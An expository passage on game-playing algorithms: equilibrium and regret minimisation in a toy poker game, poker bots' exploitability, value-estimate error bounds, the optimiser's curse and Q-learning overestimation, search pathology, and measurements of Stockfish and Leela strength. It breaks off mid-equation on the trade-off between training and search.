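Chess players can see the whole position. A simple card game shows what changes when a player can't. Alice and Bob play for a pot of 2 chips. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only she sees it. She can bet 1 chip or check. If she checks, she wins the pot with a strong card and Bob wins it with a weak one. If she bets, Bob can fold and give her the pot, or call by adding 1 chip, in which case her card determines the winner as before.

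Alice should always bet with a strong card, since this never earns less than checking. She has to decide how often to bluff, meaning to bet with a weak card. If she bluffs with probability $b$, a fraction $b/(1+b)$ of her bets are bluffs. Calling wins Bob 3 chips against a bluff and loses him 1 against a strong card:

- If Alice never bluffs, calling is worth −1 on average.
- If she bluffs a third of the time, a quarter of her bets are bluffs, and calling is worth 0.
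- If she always bluffs, half her bets are bluffs, and calling is worth +1.

Bob sees the same thing in all three cases, so the value of calling depends on how Alice would play each card she might hold. Her best choice depends in turn on how often Bob calls. If he calls with probability $c$, a bluff earns her $2(1-c)-c=2-3c$ chips on average, which is positive when $c$ is below ⅔ and negative when it is above.

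The game's only Nash equilibrium is $b=⅓$ and $c=⅔$, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Backward induction can't find it by solving Bob's decision first, as it would solve the end of a chess game. A program also can't find it by guessing Alice's card, solving the game with both cards visible, and averaging the results. With the cards visible, Bob would call every bluff, so the calculated strategy for Alice would be never to bluff.

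### Learning an equilibrium from regret

*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson, Bowling and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm that finds such strategies by playing the game against itself many times. After each round, it calculates each action's regret, which is how much better that action would have done than the player's current mixture of actions. It weights the regret by the probability that the cards and the other player's choices lead to the decision, ignoring the probability of the player's own earlier choices.

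If $R(a)$ is the total regret for action $a$ so far, the next round uses the probabilities

$$\sigma(a)=\frac{\max(R(a),0)}{\sum_{a'}\max(R(a'),0)}.$$

This step is called regret matching. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses among them with equal probability.

Suppose Alice starts by bluffing with a weak card 50% of the time and Bob starts by calling 50% of the time. A bluff is then worth 2 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.5 and checking is worth 0, so Alice's mixture is worth 0.25. Bluffing is worth 0.25 more than the mixture and checking 0.25 less. She has a weak card half the time, so her regrets are +0.125 for bluffing and −0.125 for checking. Bob faces a strong card with probability 0.5 and a bluff with probability 0.25, so calling is worth 3 × 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.25, and his regrets are +0.125 for calling and −0.125 for folding.

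| Round | $b$ | $c$ | Alice's total regret: bluff, check | Bob's total regret: call, fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.125, −0.125 | +0.125, −0.125 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.125, +0.375 | +0.125, −1.125 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.00 | −0.250, +0.500 | +0.125, −1.000 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | … | … |

After the second round, Alice's regrets are 0.125 for bluffing and 0.375 for checking, so she bluffs with probability 0.125/0.5 = 0.25. The strategies continue to swing from round to round, but their averages over all rounds approach ⅓ and ⅔.

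Zinkevich and colleagues proved that this works for any two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, as long as the players don't forget what they have seen. If each player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, their average strategies are within $2\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium. After $T$ rounds, the guaranteed error is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, so ten times the accuracy may take a hundred times as many rounds.

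### How much a perfect opponent could win

Exploitability measures how far a strategy is from an equilibrium. It is how much less than the equilibrium result the strategy earns against an opponent who knows it and responds as well as possible. Alice's equilibrium strategy earns her 1.33 chips per hand however often Bob calls. If she always bluffs and Bob always calls, she earns 3 with a strong card and −1 with a weak one, an average of 1. Always bluffing is therefore exploitable for 0.33 chips per hand.

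Bowling, Burch, Johanson and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved*, applied a faster version of counterfactual regret minimisation to a real form of poker. Limit hold'em fixes the size of each bet, and the two-player game has about $3\times10^{14}$ decision points. After 68 days on 4,800 processor cores, the program had a strategy against which a perfect opponent could win, on average, just under a thousandth of a big blind (the forced bet that sets the stakes) per hand.

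The researchers called the game "essentially" solved because a person couldn't reliably detect such a small loss. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. Even if that person exploited every weakness in the strategy, luck would still leave an uncertainty of about one thousandth of a big blind per hand.

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips, and the two-player game has more than $10^{160}$ decision points. Programs therefore solved a smaller game that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes, then translated the solution back to the full game. The programs beat one another by small margins, which revealed little about their weaknesses.

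Lisý and Bowling (2017), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, looked for those weaknesses directly. Their method tracks the cards a program is likely to hold, given its known strategy, and chooses the bet that would earn most if neither player bet again in that hand. It won more than 3 big blinds per hand from leading programs. A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75 on average, since the forced bets alternate between half a big blind and a full one. A perfect opponent would win at least as much from the programs as this method did.

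Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, reduced this problem by calculating a new strategy during the hand. It started from a strategy for a simplified game, then solved the later parts of the game in more detail, taking into account any unusual bet its opponent made. Overnight, it extended the original strategy to cover bet sizes its opponents often used. In January 2017, it beat four professionals by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand over 120,000 hands.

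Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played against five professionals at a time in 2019. It won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 0.025. Like a chess program, it stopped searching before the end of the game. It couldn't use one fixed value for each state where it stopped, so it let every player choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand: its original strategy, and three versions of it that folded more, called more or raised more. Because opponents had this choice, a strategy that worked only if they continued in one particular way scored badly.

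With six players, even an exact equilibrium strategy would not guarantee Pluribus against losses, because two opponents can change their strategies in ways that hurt a third player. Its success is therefore evidence of how well it plays against skilled people, as is Libratus's success in two-player poker. Neither match measured exploitability, so a program that beats professionals by a small margin could still lose heavily to an opponent who knows its strategy.

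### When to exploit an opponent

An equilibrium strategy is safe, but it may not take advantage of a bad opponent. Suppose Bob calls every bet. Alice's equilibrium strategy earns 1.33 chips per hand, while never bluffing earns 1.50. But if Bob notices and starts folding to every bet, never bluffing earns only 1.00. Compared with the equilibrium strategy, never bluffing gains Alice 0.17 if Bob still calls every bet and loses her 0.33 if he has adapted, so it is worthwhile only if she thinks the chance that he has adapted is below one third.

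*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares Leela's strategy in odds games to exploiting a predictable opponent in rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses among the three options at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who always plays rock. Always playing paper beats that opponent every time, but loses if they switch to scissors. Leela similarly avoids exchanges and chooses unfamiliar pawn structures, even when this makes its position objectively worse, because people handle such positions badly. An equally strong engine would probably exploit those moves.

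A player can also choose a strategy between the two extremes. If Alice bluffs a sixth of the time, she takes half the risk and gets half the gain against a Bob who always calls. Larger games can offer better compromises. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, calculated poker strategies against an opponent who follows a predicted pattern with probability $p$ and otherwise plays the best response. By varying $p$, they found strategies that kept most of the gain from exploiting the predicted opponent and were much less exploitable themselves.

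Ganzfried and Sandholm's *Safe Opponent Exploitation* showed that a player can sometimes exploit an opponent without risking a worse result than equilibrium play guarantees. The player starts with a safe strategy, adds up what it gains from the opponent's mistakes but not from luck, and then risks no more than that total on exploiting the opponent. This can work in poker, where folding a very strong hand loses money even against an equilibrium strategy. It can't work in rock-paper-scissors, because every choice earns zero on average against a player who picks all three at random with equal probability, so the safe player never gains anything to risk.

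## How errors in estimates become losses in decisions

Evaluation functions, limited searches and models of the opponent all give a program estimates instead of exact values. An error in an estimate causes a loss only if it changes which action ranks first. Suppose three moves are worth 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50. A program that estimates them at 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 still plays the best move, although every estimate is off by 0.20. If it instead estimates them at 0.57, 0.58 and 0.50, no estimate is off by more than 0.03, but it plays the second move and loses 0.05.

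If no estimate of an action's expected utility is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, choosing the action with the highest estimate loses at most $2\varepsilon$ of expected utility compared with the best action. The loss is that large only if the estimate is $\varepsilon$ too low for the best action and $\varepsilon$ too high for the chosen one. Over a long series of choices, these losses can add up.

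### A limit on the loss

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved how large the total can get, slightly improving a result from a 1987 textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas. Their agent receives a payoff at every step and discounts later payoffs by a factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. Write $V^*(s)$ for the best achievable value of state $s$ and $\hat V(s)$ for the agent's estimate, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. The agent is greedy, meaning that it takes the action with the highest sum of immediate payoff and discounted estimate of the next state. The value $V_g(s)$ that it actually obtains then satisfies

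$$V^*(s)-V_g(s)\le\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

To prove this, let $L$ be the agent's loss in the state where it loses most. Let $a$ be the best action there and $b$ the one the agent takes. The agent chose $b$ using estimates of the next state's value, which are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ in either direction and are discounted by $\gamma$ because that state is one step away. If the agent acted optimally afterwards, $b$ could therefore be at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$ worse than $a$. But the agent keeps acting greedily, so it can lose up to $L$ more from the next state, which is $\gamma L$ after discounting. So $L\le 2\gamma\varepsilon+\gamma L$, and solving for $L$ gives the bound.

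With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 1.98. If each payoff lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, so the agent loses less than 2% of the maximum. The bound is still 198 times the largest error in any one estimate.

An agent can lose this much. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 can either wait, which gives a reward of 0.9802, or move to another state, which gives a reward of 1 now and at every later step. Both states are worth 100, because the agent can move immediately. If it estimates its present state at 100.01 and the other at 99.99, waiting and moving both look worth 99.9901. If it breaks the tie by waiting, it faces the same tie at the next step, and if it waits forever, it receives a total discounted reward of only 98.02. Ruoss and colleagues' searchless chess network failed in a similar way when it kept switching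 between winning plans.

Most losses are far smaller than the worst case, which requires a near-tie at every step and the largest possible errors in opposite directions. Errors that affect all the options equally cancel out. For example, overrating bishops doesn't affect a program's choice among moves that all keep the bishops. Random errors also cause smaller losses than the bound allows. The table shows what happens when a program compares two moves using estimates with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.05.

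| True difference between the moves | Chance of picking the worse move | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 44% | 0.004 |
| 0.05 | 24% | 0.012 |
| 0.10 | 8% | 0.008 |
| 0.20 | 0.2% | 0.0005 |

The program often chooses a worse move when the moves are close in value, but these mistakes lose little. It rarely makes a mistake when the difference is large. The average loss never exceeds about 0.012, however much the moves differ in value.

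Chess has no discounting, but Mastin and Jaillet cite similar bounds for problems that end after a fixed number of steps, and *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* extends the analysis to minimax. In chess, the same argument allows a loss of up to $2\varepsilon$ per move. Over 40 moves with errors of up to 0.01, the bound is 0.8 points out of a possible 1, so it guarantees almost nothing. But the exact minimax values in chess are only 0, ½ and 1, so a program that estimated them with errors always below ¼ would never rank a worse move above a better one and would lose nothing.

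The bound is also hard to use because calculating $\varepsilon$ requires knowing $V^*$. Singh and Yee instead use $\delta$, the largest change that one more step of backward induction would make to any estimate, which a program can calculate. $\varepsilon$ is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, however, this only limits $\varepsilon$ to 1 and the loss to 198, on a scale that ends at 100. The theorem shows that small errors can't cause unlimited losses, but it rarely gives a useful estimate of the loss.

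Singh and Yee add that an agent can fail completely while losing little discounted payoff. With $\gamma=0.9$, a goal worth 1 that is 50 steps away has a present value of only 0.005, so an agent that never reaches it loses only that amount.

### The optimiser's curse

Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest of several is usually too high, because an option is more likely to rank first when its error is positive. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. They were writing about decision analysts, whose clients choose the project with the best forecast and are then disappointed.

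If a program estimates the values of ten moves that are all worth exactly 0.50, and its errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.05, its highest estimate will average about 0.577, or 0.077 too high. This is because the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With three moves the excess would be 0.85 standard deviations, and with thirty about two. The same bias arises when a program keeps the highest-scoring of several answers from a language model.

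The program in this example loses nothing, since all ten moves are equally good. The inflated estimate does harm when the program compares it with a value that was not selected for being the highest of several estimates. Suppose the ten moves are all worth 0.45 and the opponent offers a draw, worth 0.5. The highest of the ten estimates averages 0.527, so the program will usually decline the draw and lose 0.05 on average when it does.

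The curse weakens as the options' true values get further apart, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected figures that came from a faulty simulation. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation of the noise apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, rather than the 0.22 first reported, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At a spacing of two standard deviations, the disappointment falls to 0.21 and the success rate rises to 92%.

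Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the decision-maker expected beforehand. Suppose the true values of moves have mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and an estimate $x$ has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected true value, given the estimate, is

$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(x-m).$$

This pulls every estimate towards the mean, and pulls noisier estimates more strongly. Suppose $m=0.50$ and $\tau=0.05$. A move estimated at 0.60 with $\sigma=0.05$ drops to 0.55, while a move estimated at 0.57 with $\sigma=0.02$ drops to 0.56, so the second move now ranks higher. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction changes their values but not their order, and the change in values is enough to correct the decision about the draw.

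The correction works because the adjusted figure is already the best prediction given the estimate, so learning that a move had the highest estimate gives no further reason to lower it. But the correction requires the right $m$ and $\tau$. In the ten-move example the moves don't differ at all, so the true $\tau$ is 0, and setting $\tau=0.05$ only halves the excess, from 0.077 to 0.038. If $\tau$ is set too low, the program will undervalue moves that really are exceptional.

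Decision-makers with many past cases can estimate the spread from data. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) does this for experiments, combining one overall scale with a separate adjustment for each experiment, so that results can shrink by different proportions. Another approach, cross-fitting, uses one part of the data to pick the winner and another to estimate its value. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared several corrections on simulated experiments and found that none was best in every case. Cross-fitting did best when the options were similar. When they were far apart, the winner's original estimate did best, because there was little bias to remove and a correction adds errors of its own.

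### Overestimation in Q-learning

A program that learns from its own estimates can feed the optimiser's curse back into them. Q-learning is an algorithm that learns $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as well as possible. After each step, which yields a payoff $r$ and leads to state $s'$, it moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

Taking the maximum tends to select an overestimate, and the update passes part of the error back to the previous state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this observation to Thrun and Schwartz in 1993. Suppose every state has ten equally good actions and the noise in the estimates stays at 0.05. The overestimate $b$ then grows until $b=\gamma(b+0.077)$, which is about 7.6 for $\gamma=0.99$, on a scale that ends at 100.

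If every value were too high by the same amount, the agent would still choose correctly. But the excess is larger in states with more actions or noisier estimates, so the agent tends to prefer the states it knows least about.

More data reduces the noise, but slowly. *ADDQ* (2025) proves that, in a simple test problem with $k$ actions and $n$ episodes, the overestimate is at least of the order

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{k\ln k}{n}}.$$

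When $n$ episodes are spread evenly over $k$ actions, each action gets about $n/k$ of them, which leaves noise of about $\sigma\sqrt{k/n}$ in its average, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single episode's result. The highest of the $k$ averages exceeds the mean by about $\sqrt{\ln k}$ times that noise. This bias shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many episodes.

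In 2010 Hado van Hasselt proposed double Q-learning, which uses the same idea as cross-fitting. The program learns two sets of values, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, from different data. It picks the best next action according to $Q_A$ but takes that action's value from $Q_B$:

$$r+\gamma\,Q_B\big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'}Q_A(s',a')\big).$$

The double estimate picks an action with $Q_A$ and values it with $Q_B$. An action that $Q_A$ overrates by chance is no more likely than any other to be overrated by $Q_B$, so for ten equally good actions the bias disappears. If the actions differ in value, the estimate is too low on average, because $Q_A$ sometimes picks a worse action and $Q_B$ then values it correctly on average. With two moves worth 0.55 and 0.50 and noise of 0.05, the ordinary maximum averages 0.560 and the double estimate averages 0.538, which is slightly further from the true 0.55. The double estimate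 can still be the better choice for learning, since underestimates don't attract the agent to poorly known actions.

The deep Q-network (DQN), DeepMind's program for learning Atari games, stores its values in a neural network. Its successor, Double DQN, picks an action with the current network and takes that action's value from an older copy. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, this cut overestimation by a factor of three to five on 49 games and raised median performance by 20%. But the two networks share most of their history, so their errors are far from independent. Clipped double Q-learning, from 2018, trains two networks on the same data and uses the lower of their two values. This guards against runaway overestimation but introduces some underestimation. For a single action with noise of 0.05 in each network, the lower value averages 0.028 below the truth.

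*Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) returns to van Hasselt's original design and trains two value functions that supply targets for each other. It overestimated less than Double DQN and did better overall on 57 Atari games. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) reviews several alternatives. Averaged Q-learning averages several value functions before taking the maximum, and maxmin Q-learning uses the lowest of several values for each action. Softmax methods replace the maximum with an average that gives more weight to better actions. Doubly bounded Q-learning adds a second estimate to keep double Q-learning's estimates from falling too low. Nobody has found one remedy that suits every problem, as one would expect, since the best correction depends on how much the actions' true values differ.

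### When searching deeper makes decisions worse

A minimax search takes a maximum or minimum of noisy values at every level, so searching deeper could in principle make its estimates worse. *Search Versus Knowledge* (Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko) recounts that Donald Beal found this effect in 1980 in a simple mathematical model, where values backed up from a search were slightly less reliable than the evaluations themselves. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) described an infinite class of games in which searching deeper made decisions more and more random. Researchers call this search pathology. Unlike the horizon effect, it doesn't depend on the search stopping at a bad point in the game.

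In a simple example game, each player always has two moves, and every position is either won or lost for the side to move. At the depth where the search stops, each position is won for the side to move with probability 0.618, independently of the others, and the evaluation function misjudges each one with probability 0.1.

A player can win if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. One level up, the share of won positions is therefore 1 − 0.618² = 0.618. The figure is the same at every level, so the game never becomes one-sided. The search makes mistakes in three cases:

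| Next positions, for the opponent | Frequency | Current position | Mistake occurs if | Chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both won | 38.2% | Lost | At least one looks lost | 1 − 0.9² = 19% |
| One won, one lost | 47.2% | Won | Both look won | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% |
| Both lost | 14.6% | Won | Both look won | 0.1² = 1% |

The overall error rate is

$$0.382\times0.19+0.472\times0.09+0.146\times0.01\approx0.117,$$

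so one level of search has raised the error from 10% to about 11.7%. Repeating the calculation with the new error rates for won and lost positions gives 14.1% after two levels and about 39% after ten. A program that called every position won, without looking, would be wrong only 38% of the time.

Chess programs nevertheless improve when they search deeper. One explanation is that positions reached from the same position resemble each other, since a single move leaves most pieces in place. Suppose in the example that the two next positions always have the same true value, and that won and lost positions are equally common. After searching one level, the program misjudges 19% of lost positions and 1% of won ones, so the average error rate is still 10%. After two levels, it misjudges a won position only if it has misjudged both of the lost positions that follow, which happens 3.6% of the time.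 It misjudges a lost position about 2% of the time, so the average error rate falls to 2.8%. This case is extreme because the player's choice of move never matters, but weaker resemblance can also remove the pathology.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl doubted that chess positions resemble each other enough, since one bad move can ruin almost any of them. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, found some evidence for his view. They used 20-ply Stockfish searches to judge which side was ahead, and in 40–50% of the positions they sampled, over 90% of the alternatives to the best move put the other side ahead. These figures overstate how easily one move can lose a game, because they ignored draws and counted a change from slightly better to slightly worse as a change from won to lost.

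Pearl thought deeper search helped because games contain traps that end them early, and a search can evaluate positions near a trap more reliably. In *Why Minimax Works*, Lustrek, Gams and Bratko (2005) likewise argued that a deeper search reaches positions where errors are less likely, and that this alone can remove the pathology. In the example with independent values, one extra level would help if the error rate at the new depth were below about 8.5% instead of 10%. But evaluations don't always improve fast enough. Nau found pathology in a board-splitting game of Pearl's even though the evaluation function became much more accurate towards the end.

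Sadikov and colleagues tested these explanations on a real chess ending, king and rook against king, for which a database gives the exact number of moves to checkmate. They added random errors to the database, ran minimax searches up to 32 plies deep, and compared the resulting scores with the true values. The scores hardly improved with depth, and some got worse. The optimiser's curse was responsible, because at the last level of each search White chose the position with the shortest estimated mate, which made mates look closer than they were. This bias affected all moves by roughly the same amount, so it left their order mostly intact. After the researchers subtracted the average bias, the remaining error fell sharply with depth.

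White's play against a perfect defender improved too, up to a limit that depended on the amount of noise, as long as the errors had a standard deviation below three moves. With larger errors, White could not force mate within the 50 moves allowed. The early models may therefore have made minimax look worse than it is, because they counted a shared bias as an error although it has little effect on which move ranks first.

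Monte Carlo tree search can also be pathological. Nguyen and Ramanujan built artificial games in which a player in a won position always has one move that keeps the win, while each of the other moves loses it with a fixed probability. When that probability was 1, giving UCT more simulations eventually made its choices worse at every setting they tried. At 0.9 this happened mainly with many legal moves and a large exploration bonus, and at 0.5 it almost never happened. Alpha-beta search showed the same pathology when the probability was about 0.7 or higher.

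Averaging can cause this pathology even with a perfect evaluation function. If UCT explores too evenly, wins deep in the tree become about as common after bad moves as after good ones, so the averages no longer distinguish the moves. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved this only for a very large exploration constant, about 330 for a search of 100 positions, whereas √2 is a common choice. Their experiments found pathology at much lower settings, but used imperfect evaluations with independent errors in neighbouring positions. Real evaluation functions tend to make similar errors in similar positions, so the results may not carry over to chess.

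Pathology seems to be uncommon in real games, but it does occur. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues found cases of it in two chess endings, a modified version of the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle (*When is it better not to look ahead?*, 2010). According to Nguyen and Ramanujan's summary, it was worst in games with many moves per position, little resemblance between neighbouring positions and an evaluation function with few distinct values. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) concludes that it doesn't occur often in practice. In backgammon, *PureTD* (2026) reports that search reduced the error score from 0.80 to 0.40 with one ply and 0.29 with two. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting decision quality against the amount of computation before relying on tree search in a new domain.

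## What approximation costs chess and Go programs in practice

The Stockfish developers have measured how much computation matters in chess by playing the engine against itself with unequal time. In one match of 1,000 games between two copies of an older version, one copy had about a minute per game and the other had eight minutes. The copy with more time won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434. That is a lead of 218 Elo (±16), or about 73 Elo for each doubling of time.

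Such matches compare one approximation with another. Measuring how far either is from perfect play requires games or endings that someone has solved.

### What time and speed are worth

Extra time adds more strength in fast games. With ten seconds per game, Stockfish on eight processor cores beat Stockfish on one core by 327 Elo, but lost by 66 Elo to one core with eight times as long. Eight times the time therefore added roughly 390 Elo (327 + 66), or 130 per doubling. In the one-minute games, it added 218 Elo, while eight cores added 179. Extra cores help a little less than extra time because they repeat some of one another's work.

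Newer versions of Stockfish also gain less from extra time. In five-second games, 20% more time added about 38 Elo (±4) to Stockfish 7 and about 25 (±7) to Stockfish 15. The developers ran the test with three sets of openings, and the drop was about the same with two and smaller with the third.

In the same tournament, Stockfish 12, the first version to evaluate positions with a neural network, was 174 Elo stronger than Stockfish 11. Stockfish 11 gained about 40 Elo from 20% more time, so it would have needed a little over twice the time to match the gain from the better evaluation function.

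The table gives Stockfish 17's Elo lead over Stockfish 14. That lead is the source of the earlier estimates that Stockfish 14 needs about six times as long to keep up in fast games and 16 times as long in slower ones.

| Stockfish 14's time, as a multiple of Stockfish 17's | Stockfish 17 has 10 seconds | Stockfish 17 has 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +165 | +164 |
| 4 | +42 | +88 |
| 6 | +7 | +63 |
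| 8 | −18 | +46 |

With equal time, Stockfish 17's lead is the same at both speeds. Its opponent needs a larger multiple of time to cancel that lead in slower games because each doubling adds less Elo there. The slower test stopped at eight times the time, with Stockfish 17 still ahead, so the factor of 16 appears to be an extrapolation. It is reasonable because going from four to eight times the time cut the lead by 42 Elo, and another doubling would remove most of the remaining 46.

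In the Computer Chess Index (2026) ratings, Stockfish 18's lead over Stockfish 10 shrinks as the time limit increases, from 424 points at the shortest of three limits to 305 at the middle one and 272 at the longest.

The developers also measured the value of NNUE's incremental updates to its first layer. Turning the updates off slowed the engine by 46%, from 1.29 million to 0.70 million positions a second, and made it 68 Elo (±9.5) weaker in one-minute games. The evaluations are the same either way, so the engine was weaker only because it searched fewer positions. The drop is about 76 Elo for each halving of speed, close to the 73 per doubling in the older test.

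In an earlier test, even a 1% increase in speed added about 2.1 Elo in ten-second games and 1.4 in one-minute games.

### How draws and openings change the figures

Elo differences in chess depend heavily on the starting positions. With a minute each, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 164 Elo in games from one set of openings and by only 72 in games from another.

The first set, called UHO, consists of unbalanced openings from human games, in which one side already has a clear advantage. The second consists of short, mostly balanced openings. In both tests the engines played each opening twice and swapped colours, so neither benefited from a better starting position. The developers recorded how the 35,840 pairs of games ended in each test:

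| Stockfish 17's points from two games | Unbalanced openings | Balanced openings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or ½ | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 14.7% | 62.0% |
| 1½ | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 3.3% |

From a balanced opening, the weaker engine can make several small errors and still draw both games. An unbalanced opening starts near the boundary between a draw and a win, so the stronger engine can often win with the better side and draw with the worse one, scoring 1½ points out of 2. If every pair of games ended that way, it would score 0.75 per game, which corresponds to a 191 Elo advantage.

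To reduce the effect of the openings, the developers use a measure that ignores tied pairs. If $n_k$ is the number of pairs in which an engine scored $k$ points, its lead is

$$-100\log_{10}\frac{2n_0+n_{1/2}}{2n_2+n_{3/2}}.$$

This gives Stockfish 17 a lead of 221 points with unbalanced openings and 205 with balanced ones. The two leads are nearly the same, though they are not on the ordinary Elo scale. Time factors such as "six times as long" also depend less on the openings, because two engines that score 50% against each other are equally strong on any rating scale.

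So the Elo gain from doubling a program's time varies. In the one-minute games above, giving Stockfish 14 eight times as long reduced its deficit by 118 Elo with unbalanced openings and by 64 with balanced ones, or 39 and 21 per doubling. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the first paper on AlphaZero, similarly notes that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in chess compared with shogi or Go.

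Frequent draws don't prove that engines are close to perfect either. If two engines draw nearly every game, they may rarely make a mistake that changes the result, or they may overlook the same mistakes.

### Comparisons with tablebases

Endgame tablebases give exact results for positions with few pieces, so one way to measure how much strength an engine loses by approximating those positions is to see how much it improves when it can consult the tables. In ten-second games from unbalanced openings, six-piece tablebases added about 15 Elo to Stockfish 6 and 16 to Stockfish 11. The gain fell to 7 with Stockfish 12, which uses a neural network, and to 2.7 with Stockfish 15, with a margin of error of 1.4. Without the tables, Stockfish 15 would lose only about 0.004 points per game against a copy that had them.

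Most of the benefit came from the larger endgame tables. For a development version of Stockfish 10, four-piece tables added nothing measurable, five-piece tables added 9 Elo and six-piece tables added 20. The six-piece gain fell to about 11 Elo in one-minute games, where the engine had more time to calculate the endings itself.

Engines err in endings more often than these gains suggest, because an error lowers an engine's rating only if a game reaches that ending, the result is still open, and the opponent takes advantage.

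Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela's moves directly. They took every three- and four-piece position in the endings they studied in which at least one move would change the result under perfect play, and counted how often Leela chose such a move. The results for the six four-piece endings, with 20.6 million positions in all, were:

| Network | Mistakes using the policy alone | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
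|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong network from 2021 | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

With search, the strong network made 714 mistakes, about one in 29,000 positions. Of these, 423 were in endings with a king and pawn on each side. It made none in the three-piece endings.

A short search usually corrected the policy but could choose the wrong move. In one position, two king moves won and a third drew. The network rated the position after the drawing move highest, at 0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.85 for the better of the two winning moves. Leela still selected the drawing move after 1,600 simulations and switched to a winning move only after about 12,000.

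Haque and colleagues counted a move as an error only if it changed the position's minimax value. They did not count a move that turns a mate in five into a mate in thirty, because the position is still a win. Such a move may still hurt the winning side in a real game, since it gives that side more chances to go wrong and brings the fifty-move draw closer. The researchers left this effect for later work.

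Chess players often measure an error by how many pawns the engine's evaluation drops. This can overstate the error, since a fall from +8 to +5 barely lowers the player's expected score.

The newer *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the two leading engines, Stockfish 15.1 and Leela, in endings with three to five pieces, mostly without search. Stockfish made a mistake in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. When the engines searched 400 positions per move in four of the endings, both made far fewer mistakes. The researchers set both engines to a rating of 2850, so the figures don't describe either at full strength.

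Some of Stockfish's errors looked surprisingly basic. With a queen and rook against a pawn, it was attacking the pawn in 87% of the won positions it misplayed, but in only 57.5% of the positions it played correctly. The lack of search is probably part of the reason, since Stockfish's quiescence search would normally play out the captures first.

Neither study goes beyond five pieces. Nobody can calculate a similar error rate for the middlegame, where most games between people are decided.

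### Training or search

A designer with limited computation can use it to train a better network or to search further during play. Hex is useful for comparing the two because a program called MoHex plays it perfectly on boards up to 9×9. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks of different sizes by AlphaZero's method and saved 2,800 versions of them during training, the best of which matched MoHex.

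Ten times the training computation added about 500 Elo in the range between random and perfect play. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. A program with twice as much training computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of their games.

Jones noticed that a very simple game gives the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two-thirds of the time, and one with ten times as many wins ten times out of eleven, which is a lead of 400 Elo. The similarity might mean that each program in effect samples strategies and plays the best one it finds, but Jones treats it as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

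He then varied the amount of search on a 9×9 board. A program given ten times the training could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, for example ten positions per move instead of 150. This trade-off held down to one position per move.

Training happens once, while the program pays for search at every move, so the best balance depends on how much the program will play. Let $T$ be the cost of training and $S$ the total cost of all later searches. Jones's result means that, for a fixed strength, $S$ is proportional to $T^{-1.18}$, because $10^{1.18}\approx15$. The total $T+S$ is then lowest when

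$$T=1.18\,S,$$

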